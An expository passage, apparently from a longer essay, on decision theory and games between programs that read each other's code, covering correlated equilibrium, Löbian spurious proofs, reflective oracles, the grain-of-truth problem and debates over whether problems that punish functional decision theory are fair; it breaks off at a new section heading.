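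No value of q separates well-posed games from ill-posed ones. Cooperation becomes stable at q = 10/19, but that threshold depends on the payoffs, and it would be two thirds if defecting paid an extra $5 instead of $1. The commenter therefore has to ban every leak, including a guilty expression, or else choose a permitted amount of leakage, and the definition of a well-posed game gives no basis for that choice. The accuracy of the observation also doesn't affect whether the observed fact is settled before anyone responds to it.

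## Can a player's own reasoning be part of the game?

A modeller can also include a player's reasoning in the description of the game. Game theorists have done this in one form since the 1980s.

### States of the world that include choices

Savage's theory of choice separates what an agent does from the state of the world. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) dropped that separation. In its model, a state specifies everything any player might be unsure of, including every player's action. Each player has some information about which state is actual, and always knows their own action. All the players start from the same probabilities, and their probabilities later differ only because they learn different things. A player is rational at a state if, given that player's information, no other action has a higher expected payoff.

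Aumann's examples include this version of Chicken:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three equally likely states, one for each cell except the crash, and each player knows only their own action. A player who swerves thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. A player who goes straight knows the other swerves, and gets 7 instead of the 6 they would get by swerving. Both players are therefore rational at every state, and each gets 5 on average.

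This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which nobody gains by departing from the action that the state assigns to them. Aumann proves that players who are rational at every state always produce one. Frahm (2016) disputes that rationality makes it unavoidable in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*. The result depends heavily on the shared starting probabilities. Aumann shows that without them, both players can expect to win 3 in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss.

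The model seems to force players to do whatever the state specifies. Aumann replied that it describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose and so treats their choices like any other unknown fact. The players remain free, but each has to adopt the observer's position for a while, because working out what the others expect means considering actions the player knows they won't take. Players' evidence about the others is the information that led to their own choice, not the choice itself.

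Including the players' choices in the states doesn't make one player's choice respond to the other's. In the standing example, suppose there are two equally likely states, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both defect. A player who cooperates then knows that the other does too. But Aumann's test counts cooperating as irrational, because it compares the player's $10 with the $11 they would earn by defecting while the other player still cooperated. The player cooperates in every state they consider possible, so the $11 has to come from the payoff table, which Aumann keeps separate from the states.

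### Choosing $1 over $10

A program that reasons about its own source code may not have a payoff table. It then has to work out what would happen if it took actions it won't take, using the same description that determines what it will do. *Decision Theories* shows how this can go wrong in a one-player game that pays $1 for output a and $10 for output b.

Naive decision theory, which picks the output with the highest payout it can deduce, should prove "if a, then $1" and "if b, then $10", and output b. But these steps are just as consistent:

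1. Prove "the output is a".
2. Prove "if the output is a, the payoff is $1".
3. Prove "if the output is b, the payoff is $0".
4. Output a.

Step 3 is true, though it looks false, because in the logic that such programs use, "if P, then Q" means only that P is false or Q is true. The output is a, so "the output is b" is false, which makes every statement beginning "if the output is b" true, whether it ends with $0 or a million dollars. The program happens to find the one about $0 and stops searching.

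Step 1 seems to depend on the program's choice before the program has made it. Löb's theorem can supply the proof. Let S be the statement "a pays $1, and if the output is b, the payoff is $0", and suppose the program first looks for a proof of S. If S has a proof, the program finds it and outputs a, which makes S true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

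According to *Decision Theories*, a reasoning module can mislead an agent in this way without proving anything false, and malicious code in the game can do the same to an agent whose own module is good. Forbidding step 1 doesn't help, because statements about numbers can encode statements about the program, and no program can recognise every encoding of itself.

The game is still well posed, because the program has one definite result, $1. But its method of working out what b would have paid has failed.

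Another post, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes a more careful program. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length and takes the action with the highest proven payoff. If the limit is high enough to include the short proof of "if b, then $10", the program outputs b. It would output a only if it found a proof that a pays more than $10. It would then get $1, so the proof system would have proved something false.

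This program never proves that it will output b. To do so, it would have to prove that there is no proof that a pays more. That would require proving that its own proof system is consistent, which the system can't do. The statement "if a, then $1,000" is true because the program doesn't output a, but the system can't prove it. The program is safe because it acts only on what it can prove.

A comment beneath the post shows that this protection disappears if the program uses probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, but a faulty module assigns 99% probability to the statements "if the program takes action 1, it gets 1" and "if the program takes action 2, it gets 5." The program takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the program didn't take action 1, so checking how often the module is right wouldn't reveal the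 fault.

It is also dangerous to give the program an axiom that it always picks the better action. In the $1 and $10 game:

1. Since a pays $1 and b pays $10, the output isn't a.
2. Since the output isn't a, it's true that "if a, then $20".
3. Since a pays $20 and b pays $10, the output isn't b.

The program has to output one of the two, so its axioms contradict each other. A commenter concluded that the theory that produces the arguments should not include the rule for turning them into actions. This resembles the demand that a player's decision mechanism stay outside the game, but is much weaker. The program may still read its own source code, because that code specifies what the program does when it *finds a proof* of a statement, not when the statement is merely true.

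### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, suggested a fix called "playing chicken with the inconsistency". Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action immediately.

If the program proved "the output is a", it would have a proof that the output isn't b, so it would output b and the proof would be wrong. If the proof system proves only true statements, no such proof exists. The misleading statement "if b, then $0" has no proof either, because together with the genuine "if b, then $10", it would show that the output isn't b.

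The rule has several costs:

- **It is only as good as the axioms.** If the proof system contains a mistake, the program may take an action because it has proved that it won't, however bad the action is.
- **A complete check never ends.** Like FairBot, the program needs a limit on proof length to be sure of halting, and it is then protected only against proofs that fit within the limit.
- **Other programs can't prove what it will do.** If Peano arithmetic proved that the program cooperates with FairBot, it would also prove that the program doesn't defect, and the program would defect. So there is no such proof, FairBot defects, and the program gets at most $1.

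The last drawback arises only in games with several players. If a program ensures that its own proof system cannot prove what it will choose, opponents who use the same system cannot prove it either, including opponents who would have rewarded cooperation.

Human players who rely only on proof face a similar problem. In *Undecidable Statements in Game Theory*, Ewerhart (1997) studies a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The players act only on what their assumptions provably imply, and it is undecidable whether a rational player could depart from the standard solution. Ewerhart suggests avoiding the problem by giving each player a private model of the opponents.

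### Two limits on what players can think and predict

The trouble so far came from a program's proofs about itself. Beliefs about other people's beliefs have a limit of their own. Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, start from this sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. An "assumption" here is Bob's strongest belief about Ann, the one that implies all his others. If Ann does believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is right, so she doesn't believe that it's wrong. If she doesn't, then what she thinks he assumes is wrong, so she does believe that it's wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so nobody can have this combination of beliefs.

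In the formal version, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states, and in each state a player regards certain states of the other as possible. Ann *believes* a statement about Bob if it holds in every state of his that she regards as possible. She *assumes* it if it holds in those states and no others. A model is complete for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other that the language can express and that is true in some state. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and can describe the players' beliefs. They trace each model's incompleteness to a short list of simple statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing".

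In small models, counting is enough to show this. If Ann and Bob have two states each, Bob's states form three non-empty sets, but Ann can assume only one set in each of her states, so there is at least one set she never assumes. The theorem also covers infinite models in which the language has few enough statements for each to be matched with a state.

Suitable models do exist if players only have to be able to *believe* every possible statement, not assume it. They also exist if Ann has to be able to assume everything about Bob but not the other way round, much as one-way inspection avoids the circularity of two-way inspection. Forbidding the word "not" also makes such models possible. Avoiding self-reference may not be enough, since *A Yabloesque paradox* (Başkent, 2018) gives a related paradox without it.

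Every strategy profile still has an outcome when a belief model has a hole, so the theorem doesn't make games ill posed. The theorem is more of a problem for theorists who want players to be able to think about the game in the same terms as theorists do. Some justifications of backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first, need complete models, so theorists have had to restrict the players' language to get them.

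In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore asked what two machines could predict about each other after exchanging their Gödel numbers. A universal machine, which can run any program, can simulate the other, but he argued that it can't both predict every opponent perfectly and take part in the game. If a program always halted with a correct prediction of any player, someone could write a player that runs this program on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. Binmore concluded that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

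More computing power doesn't solve the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers machines that can use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether an ordinary program will ever stop. Such a machine can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict other machines that use the oracle.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

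Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is an oracle that answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle. A machine asks, "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?" For machines that halt, the oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

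The last rule handles a player that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above ½, the oracle would always answer yes, and M would never output 1. If 1 − x were below ½, the oracle would always answer no, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be ½, which means the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability and M outputs 1 half of the time.

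A player can use such an oracle to choose between two actions. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (payoff of action 1 − payoff of action 0 + 1),

averaged over what the other players do. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the player asks whether E outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. E may run the opponent's program, but that program just asks the oracle one question of its own, so nothing loops.

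In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Player 1 wins by matching, so heads is worth q and tails 1 − q, and player 1's machine outputs 1 with probability q. Player 2's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. The oracle's rules then require that:

- player 1 always shows heads if q > ½ and always shows tails if q < ½;
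- player 2 always shows heads if p < ½ and always shows tails if p > ½.

If q were above one half, player 1 would always show heads, so player 2 would always show tails and q would be 0. If q were below one half, player 1 would always show tails, so player 2 would always show heads and q would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so q = ½, and p = ½ by the same reasoning. This is the equilibrium of matching pennies. The randomness comes from the oracle, because each player only asks which action is better and the oracle can answer consistently only by tossing a coin.

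The same thing happens in every finite game with rational-number payoffs. A player following the oracle never takes an action when another would be better, given what the other players do. When this is true of every player, they are in a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players are in equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions follow its rules.

It isn't obvious that such an oracle exists, since it has to obey its rules for infinitely many questions at once. The proof treats an oracle as a list of probabilities, one for each question:

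1. Start with any list of answers and work out how machines would behave if they received those answers.
2. Find every list that would be correct for machines behaving that way. Where a probability is exactly p, any odds are correct.
3. Look for a list that is among its own corrections.

A generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists, provided the set of corrections is convex and has no sudden gaps as the starting list changes. Allowing random answers satisfies both conditions. If answers could not be random, the correct answer about M would jump from yes to no as x passes one half, and no answer would be its own correction.

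These players also avoid misleading proofs about what they won't do. To evaluate an action b, they replace their own output with b in the program that describes the world and run it from there, rather than assuming "the output is b" and deducing what follows. They then compare the results for each action. Causal decision theory evaluates actions the same way, but someone has to specify where in the program the action goes. The players also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as causal decision theory recommends. With payoffs divided by $11, defecting is always better by 1/11, so the machine for "defect" outputs 1 with probability 6/11 whatever the opponent does, and the oracle always answers yes.

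### Whose oracle?

Many oracles obey the rules, and they can lead to different results. Suppose two programs each query the oracle about whether the other cooperates with probability greater than one half, and cooperate if the answer is yes. Three oracles are consistent with these programs. Under one, both programs always cooperate and get $10 each. Under another, both always defect and get $1 each. Under the third, both cooperate half of the time and average $5.50 each. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that makes the players play it.

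The description "the players share a reflective oracle" alone therefore fails the last question on the checklist, because something besides the programs and chance affects the outcome. Specifying a particular oracle fixes this by making the oracle part of the rules, which the players don't choose, like the default action in a tournament with a time limit.

In Fallenstein and colleagues' model, separate questions get independent random answers, so players in Chicken can't reach Aumann's correlated equilibrium, which gives each of them 5 on average. In the only equilibrium where both players randomise, each swerves two thirds of the time and gets about 4.67 on average.

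So far, the players have known what game they're playing and which programs they face. Players who have to learn this from experience run into the *grain of truth* problem, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. A player can learn to predict opponents by updating probabilities if the player's initial beliefs give some chance, however small, to what the opponents really do. If everyone learns this way, the strategies that players consider possible must include the best responses to beliefs about those same strategies.

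Small solutions are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one is the set of strategies that cooperate until some date or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to build a far larger class, in which a learner's environment may contain other equally powerful learners.

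*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed and extended this work. Its class of strategies includes every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. If a programmed strategy might never halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to some action, so every combination of strategies has a result. In a known repeated game, the learners' play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, learners who care almost entirely about the current round end up showing each side about half the time.

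When the players don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. For any computable game, the chance that a player's strategy is within a small margin of the best response approaches 1 over time. An agent can also use the oracle to predict its own later actions while choosing the current one, the kind of self-prediction that Levi allows.

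These results seem to conflict with *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001), which presents games where perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other when they are unsure of each other's payoffs. In matching pennies, for instance, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. If a small random amount is added to each payoff, an exact tie has probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their model doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as adjustments. The oracle can also shift the players' beliefs enough, through the programs that never halt, to produce exact ties.

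No ordinary program can compute the answers of an oracle this powerful. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep improving its estimates of their answers but can't determine how close the current estimate is. A player with a deadline would have to move without knowing whether the estimate was good enough.

Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share one oracle. They think it makes more sense for an agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. The assumption matters in Chicken because players with different oracles can crash. This happens if player 1's oracle belongs to the equilibrium in which player 1 goes straight, and player 2's oracle belongs to the one in which player 2 goes straight.

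### Determinism, computability or completeness

No predictor can be deterministic, run as an ordinary program, and be right about every player who can call it, because a player could call the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. To make the reasoners part of the game, a modeller has to give up at least one of these properties.

With a limit on proof length, FairBot loses only completeness, since it fails to prove some true statements about its opponents. A full reflective oracle covers every program but is neither deterministic nor computable.

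For a small enough problem, one can keep computability and give up only some of the rest. If a finite list of machines makes a limited number of queries, all about machines on the list, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct an ordinary game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers. Any method for finding equilibria will then produce the oracle. Matching pennies needs only two queries, and the oracle can answer both by flipping a fair coin.

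## Is any decision procedure best when opponents can read it?

Someone who can read a program can write an opponent solely to make that program lose, just as a player can defy a predictor. The commenter on the 2012 tournament used this to argue that no decision procedure is correct there.

### Opponents that punish one program

In the standing example, any program X is the worst possible entry against some field of opponents. In that field, every opponent reads the text of the program it meets, defects if that text is X, and otherwise cooperates. X therefore gets $1 a round if it defects and nothing if it cooperates, while every other program gets $11 for defecting or $10 for cooperating.

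A programmer can write such an opponent only in a language that lets one program quote another, and Tennenholtz's language doesn't allow this. An opponent that contains the whole text of X is also longer than X, and the commenter guessed that the "smarter" program would usually win.

X can escape punishment by adding a redundant STOP command. To punish a decision method however it is written, an opponent would have to recognise every program that uses it, which no program can do in general. So the argument works better against a particular text than against something like causal decision theory, which countless texts could implement.

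The argument shows that no program is best against every population of opponents. It doesn't show that the game lacks an outcome map, since X and its punisher produce one definite result, as does any other pair of programs that halt. A program can also still be best against a given population. If programs don't randomise, an entry gets $0, $1, $10 or $11 from each opponent, so only finitely many totals are possible against a finite field, and some entry achieves the highest.

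Suppose, for example, 90% of the field are FairBots, which cooperate if they can prove that their opponent cooperates with them, and 10% are programs that punish any program with FairBot's exact text. FairBot then averages $9.10 and a program that always defects averages $2, while a FairBot with one redundant line gets $10 against every opponent.

Ordinary games often have no strategy that is best against everyone. Suppose two players play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing any code. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the best plan is to defect in every round, which earns $110. Against one who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns $101. No strategy is best against both, because the two opponents behave the same way until someone defects.

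### Would anyone submit a punisher?

In the comments on *Decision Theories*, orthonormal replied that an agent trying to maximise its own payoff wouldn't behave like this. That seems right about the punisher described above. It cooperates with programs that always defect, so it gets nothing from them when it could have had $1, and a programmer who wants prizes has no reason to submit it.

But opponents who do want prizes can also react to text, as two copy-checkers do in equilibrium. Imagine two populations, each made up entirely of copies of one copy-checker, with a differently worded copy-checker in each. In each population, the local program gets $10 a round and every other program gets at most $1. No program is best in both, even though every opponent is part of an equilibrium. So the commenter's conclusion still holds, although orthonormal's reply rules out the commenter's example.

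### Fair problems

Another reply is that these problems are unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, grant that no theory can win everywhere, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow evidential decision theory. Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose the best output for its decision function instead of the best physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does at least as well as its rivals in all *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand.

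In Yudkowsky's *Fair problem class* (2017), a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's choices and policies, not on the algorithm that produces them. For example, it is fair to pay $10 to anyone who picks a certain option, but unfair to pay $10 only to those who pick it *because* it comes first in the alphabet.

In the terms used here, let r(p) be the decision rule of a program p and u(p) its payoff. A problem is fair if, for any two programs p and p′,

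r(p) = r(p′) implies u(p) = u(p′).

An opponent who reacts only to actions passes the test easily. For example, Player 2 in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma sees only Player 1's move and copies it.

When an opponent reacts to an agent's decision rule, whether a problem is fair can depend on what counts as "behaviour". In the repaired version of Transparent Newcomb, an agent who always takes one box gets $1,000,000, while an agent who takes one box only when that box is empty also ends up taking one box but gets nothing. Both act the same way but get different payoffs, so the problem is fair only if behaviour includes what an agent *would* have done.

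The phrase "the problem at hand" adds another restriction. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators because they would also cooperate with a program that always defects. This is fair if a decision rule includes responses to every opponent, but not if only the current match counts.

An opponent who reacts to the text fails the test. Two examples are the program that scans for the word "if" and the copy-checker. Call the copy-checker K, and let E be another program that cooperates if its opponent's text is K and otherwise defects. K and E have the same decision rule, since both cooperate only with K. But when K plays against K, each gets $10, while when E plays against K, E cooperates, K defects, and E gets nothing.

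Programs that only simulate their opponents treat any two programs that act alike in the same way. Against a grounded copier, for example, a program's expected payoff depends only on how likely it is to cooperate. (A time limit would spoil this, because a slow program could then get a different result from a fast one with the same decision rule.)

FairBot is harder to classify. As Barasz and colleagues emphasise, it doesn't need identical source code to cooperate, but it responds to what it can prove about a program, which can differ from what the program does. For example, an idealised program might cooperate unless Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program always cooperates, but Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. The program gets nothing from FairBot, while one that simply returns "cooperate"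 gets $10.

### Fair problems that target one theory

A problem can pass the fairness test and still put a particular theory at a disadvantage. In *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), the LessWrong contributor drnickbone gave two such problems for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. In one example, the agent may take one of ten boxes. The organiser has simulated an agent who follows timeless decision theory and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there was a tie.

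Followers of the theory do best by picking each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and they win one time in ten. Anyone else can work this out, take box 1 and win for certain. Yet the payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and the organiser doesn't check who is choosing.

Readers disputed whether this was fair. One objected that everyone except a follower of the theory knows they aren't in the simulation, and so has information the follower lacks. Another described a variant of Newcomb's problem without this imbalance. The organiser tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes, or a timeless one, who takes one. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if the simulated agent takes one box. A real timeless agent then gets $500,000 on average, and a real causal agent gets $501,000. The timeless agent can't gain by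 switching to two boxes, because its simulation would switch too and the opaque box would always be empty. The reader concluded that an agent can do as well as it possibly can and still do worse than a different agent.

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) extends the idea to every decision theory. An agent may take only one of two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 or an opaque one. The opaque box is empty if the theory being tested permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows all this.

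| What the theory permits | In the opaque box | A follower gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Nothing | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

The organiser only has to work out what the theory recommends, so nobody has to predict or inspect the agent. Causal decision theorists sometimes excuse their poor results in Newcomb's problem by saying that one-boxers were offered better options. Skalse points out that they can't say this here, because the boxes hold the same amounts for everyone.

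Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar difficulty in a footnote. Suppose Fiona follows functional decision theory, Carl follows causal decision theory, and a game punishes anyone who acts like Fiona. Fiona always loses, and Carl may win. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

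Skalse considers another reply, that followers and rivals face different problems. They are in the same surroundings and see the same things, but if they know which theory they follow, they will assign different probabilities to what is in the box. If two problems count as the same only when the agents have the same beliefs, no rival has done better than the theory's followers on the same problem. But this standard would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer and a two-boxer who can each predict their own choice also have different beliefs about the box. Defenders of functional decision theory can hardly accept this, since they rely on those comparisons.

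One could also say that a theory is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But then a rival who takes the opaque box seems to be right too, and the rational choice would depend on which theory one already follows.

### Agents that choose by proof

Benja Fallenstein turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem about agents that choose by proof. Such an agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each one, it looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome. It takes the first such action it finds, or a default action if it finds none.

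The problem may run the agent, but the agent may only prove things about the problem, which prevents an endless regress. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one action and one outcome for every combination of agent and problem. Fallenstein calls a problem fair if it's provable that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome.

Every agent T of this general kind has an "evil" problem that is fair in this sense. The problem computes what T would do in it, then pays, say, $10 to any agent that does the same and $11 to any agent that does something else. T therefore gets less than a trivial agent that always takes some other action.

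Suppose T faces its own evil problem and searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic. It can prove that it will act as T does, so it can prove that it won't get $11. A proof of "if I take action 1, I get $11" would therefore also show that T doesn't take action 1. But T would take action 1 if it found such a proof, so the proof can't exist unless Peano arithmetic proves something false. The same goes for the other actions. T then looks for a proof that some action gets it $10, finds one for action 1, and takes that action.

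More encouragingly, Fallenstein also proved that for every provably fair problem, one can add a finite number of true axioms to Peano arithmetic so that the agent finds and takes the best action. The simplest axioms to add list the outcome of each action. A follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, shows that the agent doesn't need the full list. It does at least as well as any given rival if its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. According to a comment on the post, it's enough to add that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction, doesn't prove that it proves one, and so on up to some depth, so nobody has to tailor axioms to the problem.

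These results are compatible because they depend on whether the agent or the problem is chosen first. For a given problem, some set of true axioms is strong enough. But any fixed set of axioms defines a particular agent, which has its own evil problem. Adding axioms to T lets it win $11 in the problem aimed at the old T, but the new T also has an evil problem.

Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff found that even this limited success disappears if the outcome depends on a proof about the agent's action instead of on running the agent. In their pair of problems, the agent chooses between actions a and b. The first problem gives a good outcome if Peano arithmetic proves that the agent takes a, and the second if it proves that the agent takes b. An agent that always takes a does well in the first, and one that always takes b does well in the second, but no agent of this kind does well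 in both.

The agent's action depends only on which statements have proofs. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, every statement would have a proof, so the agent would act the same way in both problems. Peano arithmetic can prove this, so if it could also prove that the agent takes a in one problem and b in the other, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

### An agent that can simulate its predictor

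Being able to prove more than a predictor can also be a disadvantage. Agent Simulates Predictor, usually credited to Gary Drescher, is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof of at most a million characters that the agent will take only that box. The agent can search through proofs that are long enough to reproduce the predictor's whole search.

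The agent therefore finds out whether the box is full. Either way, it can prove that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. There is no valid proof that the agent takes one box, so the predictor's search fails and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000, because there is a very short proof that it takes one box.

The same thing can happen in bargaining. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human and the other is a program that can simulate the human perfectly. The human reasons that the program will predict whatever they write, and writes 9. The program predicts this, and its best reply is 1.

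People disagree about whether a decision theory should handle such cases. Some think a problem deserves attention if it captures something about the real world, as this one does about bargaining. They find it unsatisfactory that better prediction should hurt. Others answer that this is simply what happens when agents interact. Bagwell's game, in which seeing the leader's move hurts the follower, supports this second view.

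Agent Simulates Predictor is unfair by the strict test. Two programs could both always take one box, but if only one has a proof of this within a million characters, only that one finds the box full. Still, the predictor is just trying to forecast an action with limited means, as any real predictor must, and isn't discriminating against anybody. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes the standard fair problem as one in which others simulate an agent's actions perfectly and know nothing about its decision theory. Real predictors will probably simulate the agent imperfectly and know something about its decision theory.

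### Does getting rich show that a choice was rational?

The case for functional decision theory rests on its followers doing better. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, had already replied on behalf of two-boxers that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards people for being predictably irrational, irrational people will do well. David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, agreed that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

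Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such problems exist. A predictor could reward people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and this wouldn't make it a good way to choose. But they say we have independent grounds for calling the alphabetical rule bad, because it does badly on almost every other problem. Whether one-boxing is irrational is still in dispute, so two-boxers can't assume that it is to explain away their losses. Like orthonormal, they add that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted action.

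That last point answers the objection that Newcomb's problem is just like the alphabetical one. But it doesn't show that winning in fair problems is the right test, and it is hard to reconcile with Fiona's game, in which a functional decision theorist loses only because of her actions.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) objects that success depends on how one measures it. In a blackmail problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, a blackmailer sends a letter only to people she predicts will pay. Paying costs $1,000, and refusing after receiving the letter costs $1,000,000. Suppose she correctly identifies everyone who would pay but mistakes 9 in 10,000 refusers for payers.

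| | 10,000 people who would pay | 10,000 people who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 10,000 | 9 |
| Average loss per person | $1,000 | $900 |
| Average loss per letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Functional decision theory recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer, even after receiving the letter. Refusers come out $100 ahead of payers when everybody is counted, but among people who have received a letter, they lose a thousand times as much. Schwarz thinks someone who has the letter should pay, because they can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares interpret "fair" in a way that suits their theory. A causal decision theorist could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

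A reader defended functional decision theory in the comments, arguing that the situations in which its followers do worse can't occur if the predictor is perfect and are rare if it is merely good. The reader conceded that someone could punish people for following the theory, but said that no theory can protect its followers from this. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors. He agreed that selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average across a population, but thought it more appropriate to compare theories across decision problems, however those problems arose. He admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test.

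A more recent post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, tries to resolve this impasse by proposing that functional decision theory is an account of which commitments to make. Both sides agree that it would be good to commit to refusing blackmail of this kind. So an agent could commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to commit to. According to the post, this agent would act just like a functional decision theorist, without having to claim that each act is rational when it is performed.

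The post applies this to a problem by William MacAskill, in which an agent can take a box that visibly contains a bomb or pay $100 for a safe one. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases planted the bomb because she expected the agent to pay. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb. Judged in advance, this choice saves $100 at a tiny risk of a horrible death, a trade that anyone who values their life at less than $10²⁶ would accept. This makes the recommendation easier to understand, but it's still hard to believe that anyone should act on it.

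In a program game, submitting a program is a commitment. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit a program that refuses blackmail, or one that cooperates with its own copies, because the submission itself causes the good result. The programmer doesn't face the disputed question of what to do once a blackmail letter has arrived. But committing to a program doesn't protect the programmer from opponents who punish that program.

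### Which algorithm is a machine running?

MacAskill raises a different doubt in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). What functional decision theory recommends can depend on whether a predictor is running the same algorithm as the agent, and MacAskill thinks there may be no fact of the matter. In one example, a foreign calculator works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Nothing about the machines themselves settles whether the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm or runs the same one in a notation where the minus sign marks positive numbers.

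Defenders answer that the notation is harmless, because anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, and prediction requires nothing more. That resolves the calculator case but leaves open which correlations should count in general. MacAskill also describes a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Much real prediction works more like this than like a simulation. The predictor doesn't run anything like the agent's algorithm, so on a natural reading functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The problem is also unfair by the definition above, since a Scot and an English person with the same decision rule get different amounts.

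Games between submitted programs avoid most of this difficulty. The rules specify a programming language, so there is a fact about whether two texts are identical and whether they would produce the same action against a given opponent. The payoff table defines what an output means, so cooperating is whatever gives the other player $10. It can be impossible to *compute* whether two programs have the same decision rule, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

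### Fairness and well-posedness

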